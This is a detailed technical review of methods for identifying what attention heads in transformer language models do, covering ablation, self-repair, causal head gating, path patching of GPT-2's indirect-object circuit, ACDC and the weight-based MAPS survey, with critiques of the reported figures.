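With one control, p cannot be lower than 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

The control heads must also come from the same layers as the heads they are compared with. Xu trained the same model again from a different random seed and identified four recall heads in layers 6 and 7. Removing them cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, but removing the four layer 0 heads in the same positions as the first model's recall heads cut it to 0.251. Xu concludes that both models use the same heads in layer 0. However, the random control heads came from layers 6 and 7, so the control does not show the effect of removing four random heads from layer 0. Heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four from 16, so general damage to layer 0 is a more likely explanation than both models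 settling on the same four heads.

### Direct and total effects

A head can affect a logit directly, by writing to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components write. Multiplying the head's output by the unembedding gives the direct effect, provided the final normalisation keeps its original scale. Ablation measures the total effect, because removing the head's output also changes what later components write.

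Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the two measures. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

When the replacement comes from an unrelated prompt, the head's new direct effect is usually close to zero. Its direct effect therefore changes by about minus its original value, as in these examples:

| Original direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Interpretation |
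|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Later components make no net difference |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Later components make up for 60% of the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Later components also perform worse |
| 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | The head works entirely through later components |

Rushing and Nanda treat negative values for helpful heads as downstream breakage rather than self-repair. The formula gives only the net result, so a single value may combine compensation by some later components with worse performance by others.

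### How large is self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. For example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot explain why it learned to compensate.

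Heimersheim and Nanda put the recovery in that study at about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation would show only about 30% of it. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on text similar to the training data, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the right answer's logit rose.

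Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, which lowers the factor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss without any other head compensating.

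Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They describe this as a rough figure, partly because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Zero ablation can increase this offset. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, zeroing a head that supported the right answer sometimes raised that answer's logit. That layer's MLP runs in parallel with its attention heads, so only the normalisation could have caused the increase.

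Other apparent repair comes from components that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though no backup has taken over. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested.

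This kind of cancellation may be common even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The effect was absent in GPT-2, the source of many published head labels. The average alignment between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output. MLPs seem to do most of the correcting, so a head's direct effect may overstate how much of its output survives the next few layers.

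Self-repair is usually incomplete, so very important heads still tend to stand out in ablations. It is harder to judge borderline heads and heads with close substitutes, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the normalisation scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation. Reporting both the direct and the total effect also helps, because a large gap between them shows that later components are responding.

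### Causal Head Gating

Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, just before W_O. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 is the same as zero ablation. They keep the model's weights fixed and train only the gates, which takes minutes. The method minimises

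L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G_h)

where y is the correct text for prompt x, G_h is the gate for head h, and σ⁻¹(g) = log(g / (1 − g)), limited so that it cannot become extreme. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second applies slight pressure on every gate, towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative.

This pressure is necessary because a head that makes no difference could otherwise end up with any gate value. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that starting point in two ways. Positive λ gives G⁺, which keeps a head unless it does harm. Negative λ gives G⁻, which removes a head unless it helps. The two values determine three scores:

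- Facilitating: G⁻
- Interfering: 1 − G⁺
- Irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The formula for irrelevance in the list comes from the paper's table of roles and matches the definition. The paper's running text gives a different formula, G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would score the last head at 0.0025 even though its gate follows the pressure in both directions.

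Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, commonsense and mathematics questions, and fitted the gates ten times for each combination of model and question type. Removing the heads with the highest facilitating scores lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant heads changed it little, and removing interfering heads raised it. The scores therefore predicted the effects of removing heads, but this agreement was likely because the test used the same measure as the fitting and started from the fitted G⁺ gates.

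With a threshold of 0.5, about 26% of heads were labelled facilitating for syntax and 27% for commonsense, compared with 53% for mathematics. These are averages, and there were large differences between fits. The table shows the percentage of heads labelled facilitating in all ten fits, followed by the percentage labelled facilitating in at least one.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
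|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Commonsense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

Across fits, the syntax labels are closer to random than to perfectly stable, while the mathematics labels are much more consistent. If each syntax fit had labelled a random 26% of heads, about 95% of heads would have received the label at least once and almost none would have received it every time. If the labels had been perfectly stable, every fit would have labelled the same 26% of heads.

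Nam and colleagues interpret the variation as evidence that several sets of heads can each support the task. This fits with the redundancy in Xu's small model, though some of the variation may come from the fitting process. When two heads can replace each other, G⁻ may keep one and remove the other, so a head labeled "irrelevant" may still contribute in the normal model. Labeling a head therefore requires more than one fit.

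The labels do not describe what a head does. A head labeled as facilitating mathematics might help with arithmetic, with reading the question or with formatting the answer. An interfering head might be useful on other text. The score also does not show where the head attends, what it writes or which later heads use its output.

A contrastive version of the method narrows this down by training one set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used six simple word tasks, such as forming plurals, and presented each task through examples or an instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the gates suppressed instruction-following, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. When they suppressed learning from examples, accuracy fell to 0% with examples,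 but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. The two abilities therefore depend on partly different heads, and the separation is cleaner for some tasks than for others.

The contrastive objective subtracts the loss on the prompts to forget from the loss on the prompts to keep. Both losses, as printed, contain the same λ term, so the term cancels out and puts no pressure on the gates. Anyone reimplementing the method should check how the original code handles this, because without that pressure, a head that makes no difference to either kind of prompt may still have a gate near 1.

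## Tracing what a head acts on with path patching

Ablation can show how much a model depends on a head, but not which later components use the head's output. Path patching changes a head's effect along one chosen path and leaves its other paths unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in their IOI study and used it to trace GPT-2 small's answer backwards from the logits to heads in the first layer. Most of the role names in that study depend on which path led to the head.

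### The algorithm

Path patching requires an original prompt, an altered prompt, a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is the head under test. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues used an altered prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no single correct answer. The algorithm runs the model four times:

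1. Run the altered prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from step 1, and freeze every other head at its output from step 2. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond to the change. Record the value that each receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, and let everything after them respond normally. Measure how far the logit difference moves from its original value.

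Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to the receivers that passes through another head. In step 4 the sender has its normal output again, so only the receivers carry the change. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Patching a head's whole output is simpler. It replaces the head's output with its output on the altered prompt and lets all later components respond. Suppose an early head's only effect is to steer a name mover away from "John". Patching its whole output might lower the logit difference by 2. Path patching from this head to the logits would show no effect, while path patching to the name mover's query would show a drop of about 2. Whole-output patching shows that the head matters, and path patching shows that it acts through the name mover's query. In a real model, the effects of separate paths may not add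 up to the total effect, because softmax and the MLPs are nonlinear.

Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs in step 3, so they count a route from a head through an MLP to the logits as direct. The other common measure of direct effect, multiplying the head's output by the unembedding, excludes that route.

The altered prompt determines what kind of role path patching can find. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number's embedding in the input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that there is a number before the hyphen, without affecting which number comes next. A researcher who used only noise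 might have concluded that the head carries the number's value.

### Working backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues began by path-patching every head to the logits at the last position of the sentence. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. They then used the attention and copying scores described earlier to check that 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to the indirect object and copy the names they attend to. Across 500 examples, the more attention one of these heads gave to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). After these checks, they called the heads name movers. For 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the copying test. The attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so they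 called these two heads negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They tested only the name movers' queries, reasoning that the values copy the name and that the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to contain much information about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect through the queries. On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they were named S-inhibition heads, with "S" standing for the subject.

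These heads could be transmitting the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' whole outputs with their outputs on specially built sentences. For example, swapping the names in the first clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the repeated name but reverses its position. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

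| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Subject and indirect object exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum describes these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 or −1, and name is 1, 0 or −1 from the top row to the bottom. The formula's average error across the six values is about 0.3. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position that matters is probably relative, since outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of John left the logit difference at 3.57.

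The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so another head must have brought the position of the first "John" there. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Both were among the three heads with the highest duplicate-token scores on 100 random tokens followed by a copy, so they were labeled duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads would. Their high prefix-matching and copying scores on random sequences, noted earlier, supported labeling them induction heads.

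Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three weaker heads: the "fuzzy" duplicate-token head 0.10 and the "fuzzy" induction heads 5.8 and 5.9.

On this task the induction heads seem to supply a position rather than a word to copy. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. They did not work out how the induction heads encode position or check the duplicate-token heads' weights.

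To find the previous-token heads that feed into heads 5.5 and 6.9, Wang and colleagues path-patched to the keys of those two heads at the word after the first "John". They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which also have the two highest previous-token scores on random sequences. This is the study's strongest agreement between a path-patching result and an independent test of a head's label.

Wang and colleagues found the last class only after removing the three name movers. The model still did almost as well, so they path-patched to the logits again. They chose the eight strongest unlabeled heads with an effect above 2% and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and head 11.2 attends more to the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and the paper's main text and appendix give conflicting accounts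 of whether it copies or suppresses the name.

| Class | Heads | Route that revealed them |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | To the logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | To the logits, with the opposite effect |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | To the S-inhibition heads' values (0.10: keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | To the S-inhibition heads' values (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
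| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | To the logits, after ablating the name movers |

### Testing the whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads by replacing all other heads' outputs with averages over the three-name sentences, leaving the MLPs in place. Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's. They set three criteria:

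- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** removing any set of circuit heads K should affect the circuit and the model equally, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** for every head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, which means the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. This percentage may be too high, because the appendix on minimality lists the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, or 74% of the model's. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the circuit with explicit connections between heads and got a logit difference of 3.24, or 79% of the model's 4.11.

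Faithfulness also did not favour the larger circuit. A naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1. Completeness separated the two circuits better. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit behaved much like the model, while the naive one did not. But a greedy search for the worst sets to remove found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, 87% of the original logit difference, and similarly large gaps for the naive one. One such set was heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not include.

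Every head passed the minimality test, but small changes were enough to pass. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 each changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's total. The test also counts changes in either direction. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so 9.6 passed as a necessary part of the circuit even though removing it improved performance.

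The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the indirect object too should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

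### A stricter measure for a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that faithfulness compares two averages, so errors can cancel. If a circuit scored 2 on half the prompts and 5 on the rest, and the model scored 3.5 on all of them, the two averages would be equal. They propose measuring the error on each prompt before averaging.

They also extend path patching to any set of paths. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, the output is

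G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input makes it possible to change one path alone:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

A hypothesis that the second layer ignores the first layer's output predicts that x₃ can come from a different text without changing the result. In general, the researcher lists the important paths and runs all the others on a different text. The score is

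proportion explained = 1 − (average error with only the listed paths intact) / (average error with none intact)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction in a small attention-only model. Here, "none intact" means that every path through the two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, takes its input from other text.

| Paths into the induction heads | Proportion explained |
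|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Adding other first-layer heads that read the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Widening the match from one token to the last three | 55.2% |
| Letting head 1.5 also respond to which earlier tokens tend to recur | 73.5% |

The last row came from looking at individual tokens where the third hypothesis failed. Head 1.5 seems to promote words that have already appeared and are likely to appear again, such as names, even without a repeated sequence to continue. The average errors reported elsewhere in the paper imply 44% rather than 55% for the third hypothesis, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

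A high score still shows only that the listed paths are sufficient on the tested text. If a model's output depends on a majority vote among identical heads, any group of heads that forms a majority would score 100%, and the remaining heads would look irrelevant even though they do the same job.

### The same circuit in GPT-2 medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the IOI study on GPT-2 medium and found the same overall arrangement. The name movers include heads 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15. Heads 12.3 and 13.4 act on their queries, as does a third head that the paper gives as 13.14 in some places and 13.13 in others. As in the original study, path patching to the values of these three heads led to duplicate-token and induction heads.

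Negative mover heads have opposite effects on the task in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name, which helps the model. This head had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues then traced a second task. After a solved example, the prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Most of the mover heads and repetition-detecting heads were the same as in the IOI task. The movers' queries depended on heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 rather than on inhibition heads. These three heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content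 gatherer heads, attend to the question and pass on which object it names. Blocking their attention to the question cut accuracy to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while doing the same to random heads left it at 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage for both tasks, which gave 32 heads in all, 25 of them (78%) in both circuits. They chose 2% because it was the lowest threshold that included the known heads for both tasks, so another threshold could give a different overlap. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much. When the model had to complete a year so that it was later than one in the prompt, only three of the circuit's 18 components were also in the IOI circuit.

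The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and head 19.1 to split all their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
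| All four | 93.7% |

This method requires knowing the answer in advance, so it is a test of the circuit rather than a way to improve the model. The gain from head 19.1 is unsurprising, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are better evidence of reuse, because redirecting them made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled the movers' contribution to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

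A head's role can also change with further training. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and repeated the original procedure. After three passes through the data, the logit difference had risen to 11.56. The backup head 10.10 had become an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they work against the task. A head's label from a base model therefore needs rechecking after fine-tuning.

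### Automating the search with ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching and a good deal of judgement about where to look next. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph whose edges connect each component's output to the inputs of later components. Starting at the logits and working backwards, it replaces the value on one edge with its value from an altered prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

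KL(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(model ‖ current circuit) < τ

where KL is the KL divergence between their predictions and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Once it has tested every edge into a component, it moves to the next component.

ACDC took eight minutes on 50 IOI prompts from one template and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. The nine included no negative name movers, and the appendix is inconsistent about whether they included any previous-token heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found heads of both classes, along with several heads that the original study had not identified, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

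The metric ACDC uses matters as much as the threshold. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it separated edges in the hand-found circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, it scored 0.87 with KL divergence but only 0.59 with the logit difference, which failed to recover the negative name movers at any threshold. ACDC also has trouble with redundancy. In a toy model where either of two heads was enough, it removed the one it tested first and kept the other.

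The hand-found circuit is the ground truth for these scores. Since that circuit fails the hardest completeness tests, an "extra" head found by ACDC could be an error or one that Wang and colleagues missed.

### Gradient approximations

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge whose value is e on the original prompt and e′ on the altered one, the estimated change in the measure L is

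ΔL ≈ (e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the slope of L at the original value, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to e′. Suppose the change in L after moving a fraction t of the way is 2t − t². The full change is 1, but the slope at the start is 2, so the estimate is twice the true change.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, the gradient-based estimates explained only 27% of the variation in true patching effects and were typically about twice as large. The method also fails completely with KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient is zero.

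Even so, the ranking of edges matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using the gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination did better than the gradients alone on the Python task. Another improvement, called integrated gradients, is to average the slope at several points between the two values. In the example above, the average slope is exactly 1. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, credits Hanna and colleagues with bringing integrated gradients to edge search.

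### From important edges to roles

A list of important edges does not show what the heads do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a different kind of language model, calls this the main drawback of automated search. To find the name and position signals for the S-inhibition heads, researchers had to start with a guess and design new sentences by hand. Variengien's 2023 blog post *Input swap graphs* proposes reducing this work by systematically analysing what happens when a component receives its activation from one input while the model processes another. Variengien used this method to extend the IOI study to three models with billions of parameters, including GPT-2 XL, and checked the findings with causal scrubbing and targeted interventions.

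Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use gradients to link heads to particular relations between words. An example is the relation between a pronoun and the earlier noun that determines its gender. The full test forces a head to give 99% of its attention to the related word and measures whether the model improves. Running it for every head and relation takes thousands of evaluations, so Maka and colleagues first compute

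score = average over examples of max over i, j of (−∂L/∂A_ij)

where A_ij is the head's attention from word i to word j, and L is a loss that falls as the model prefers the right answer more strongly. They then run the full test only on the top 3% of head–relation pairs, which cuts the cost by more than 96%.

On translation tasks, the ranking identified pairs that improved accuracy with an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Gradients for individual examples often changed sign as the attention changed, so the method depends on averaging over many examples. On IOI sentences in the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, the correlation between the scores and the true effects was 0.67. The top-scoring 3% of pairs included all 37 that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60.

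The method needs less computation because, unlike path patching, it tests whether a head would help if it attended more to a given word. A head that already attends to that word can improve only a little, and in EuroLLM, increasing the attention of such heads generally did not raise the logit difference. The method could therefore miss a working name mover and select a head that does not contribute to the model's normal answer.

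## Mapping token-to-token operations across every head

Path patching and its approximations find the heads that matter for one task. Each new task needs new prompts, and these methods miss heads that the prompts do not activate. A head's OV table does not depend on prompts, because it lists what the head would write for any token it might attend to. Researchers had mostly used these tables to check heads already found by other means. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) used them to survey whole models. Its method, MAPS (Mapping Attention heads ParameterS), uses only the weights, without running the model. It can search every head for a chosen operation, such as mapping a country to its capital, or take one head and look for its main operations.

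### The relation score

MAPS uses the OV table with its rows and columns swapped, so that each row belongs to an attended token:

M = E W_VO U

E, W_VO and U are the transposes of W_E, W_OV and W_U. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" gives the head's effect on the logit of "Paris" when it attends only to "France". In most cases, Elhelo and Geva first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping it gave better results.

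The researcher describes an operation, which the paper calls a relation, as a list of token pairs (s, t). The relation score is the share of pairs whose target is near the top of the source's row:

score = (number of pairs where t is among the k highest entries in row s) / (number of pairs)

The table below shows an imaginary head on five country–capital pairs, with k = 10.

| Source | Target | Rank of the target in the source's row | Counts? |
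|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 1 | Yes |
| France | Paris | 2 | Yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 4 | Yes |
| England | London | 12 | No |
| Egypt | Cairo | 37 | No |

The score is 3/5 = 0.6. With k = 1, only Bulgaria would count and the score would be 0.2. Elhelo and Geva set k to 1 for copying words or names and to 10 for everything else. For the Llama-3.1 models, they raise these values to 3 and 25, because the vocabulary is more than twice as large and often contains several tokens for the same word. They count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%.

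To find heads that suppress the target, they reverse the sign of each row and count again. The target must then be among the k tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

The relation score can detect regular operations that the eigenvalue copying score misses, such as mapping each year to the next. The best head for this relation in Pythia 12B scores 1.00. Because the score uses ranks within a row, the scaling factor in layer normalisation does not affect it. However, the score does not measure strength, so dividing all of a head's weights by 1,000 would not change it.

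The 15% threshold is lenient. Pythia's country-to-capital list has 32 pairs, so a head needs only five correct to pass. A head that raised the same ten capitals for every country would score 31% and pass without matching any country to its capital. Scoring the head again on shuffled pairs would reveal this, because its score would not fall. The best country-to-capital head in Pythia 12B scores 0.97, which a fixed list of ten capitals could not produce.

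Elhelo and Geva tested the threshold on random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones in each layer. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models. They ran this test partly because related words have similar embeddings, which might be enough to produce high scores. But a random matrix destroys that similarity by scrambling the embeddings. The identity matrix would be a harder control because it would show how often the target is among the tokens most similar to the source.

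### Twenty relations in six models

The survey covers 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as word to first letter), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation. The word pairs for each relation came from Wikidata, earlier datasets and ChatGPT. Elhelo and Geva kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, and dropped any relation left with 30 pairs or fewer, so some relations are missing for some models.

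The table shows how many heads reach the threshold for five of the relations. The last column shows the share of labelled heads with relations from more than one category, counting suppression as well.

| Model | Name copying | Country to capital | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter | Word to homophone | More than one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 | 60 | 45 | 4 | 0 | 38% |
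| Phi-2 | 25 | 17 | 47 | 5 | 0 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 26 | 27 | 13 | 0 | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 31 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 26 | 25 | 19 | 2 | 11% |

Most labelled heads are in the middle and upper layers. Between 20% and 36% of them suppress at least one relation. Many heads usually implement the same relation, with scores along a continuum, so there is rarely a single "capital head".

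Elhelo and Geva conclude that individual heads tend to perform more kinds of operation in smaller models, with Llama-3.1 8B as an exception. Their figures support a difference between model families better than an effect of size. The two Pythia models match each other in the share of heads that perform several kinds of operation. The two Llama models also match each other, although one is almost nine times as large as the other. The families also differ in vocabulary, architecture and the value of k.

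Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value matrices. Heads in a group often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses, because they receive the same information through W_V and differ only in how W_O transforms it.

### Checking the scores against running models

A table built from weights might not describe what a head does when the model runs, so Elhelo and Geva also ran the models. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's output at the last token by the unembedding, and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens. This gave every head a second relation score, based on its actual output, which they correlated with the first across heads.

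When they forced each head in Llama-3.1 8B to attend only to the last token, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. This test is fairly easy because a head that attends only to "England" applies its OV matrix to the residual stream there. The result therefore mainly shows that the stream still resembles the embedding MAPS starts from.

Letting the heads attend normally is a harder test. The correlation for name copying stayed at 0.95, but for word to last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Pythia and GPT-2 xl sometimes had larger drops. In Pythia 12B, for example, the correlation for name copying fell from 0.86 to 0.57. Two knowledge relations had correlations below 0.5 in Llama-3.1 8B whether or not the heads attended normally, but the best heads for them scored only 0.10 and 0.18, so there was little variation in the scores to correlate.

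The results mostly hold for source words of several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons across 11 relations and three models, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below its single-token value. Some of these correlations were already weak for single-token words, such as the in-context correlation for name copying in Pythia 12B, which fell from 0.38 to 0.33.

For the causal test, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts that require a relation, such as "The capital of Egypt is", and zeroed heads at the last position, starting with the highest relation scores. They compared the damage with that from removing equally many random heads, and with the effect of the same removal on other tasks. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

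| Relation | Heads above 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following | 22 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
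| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

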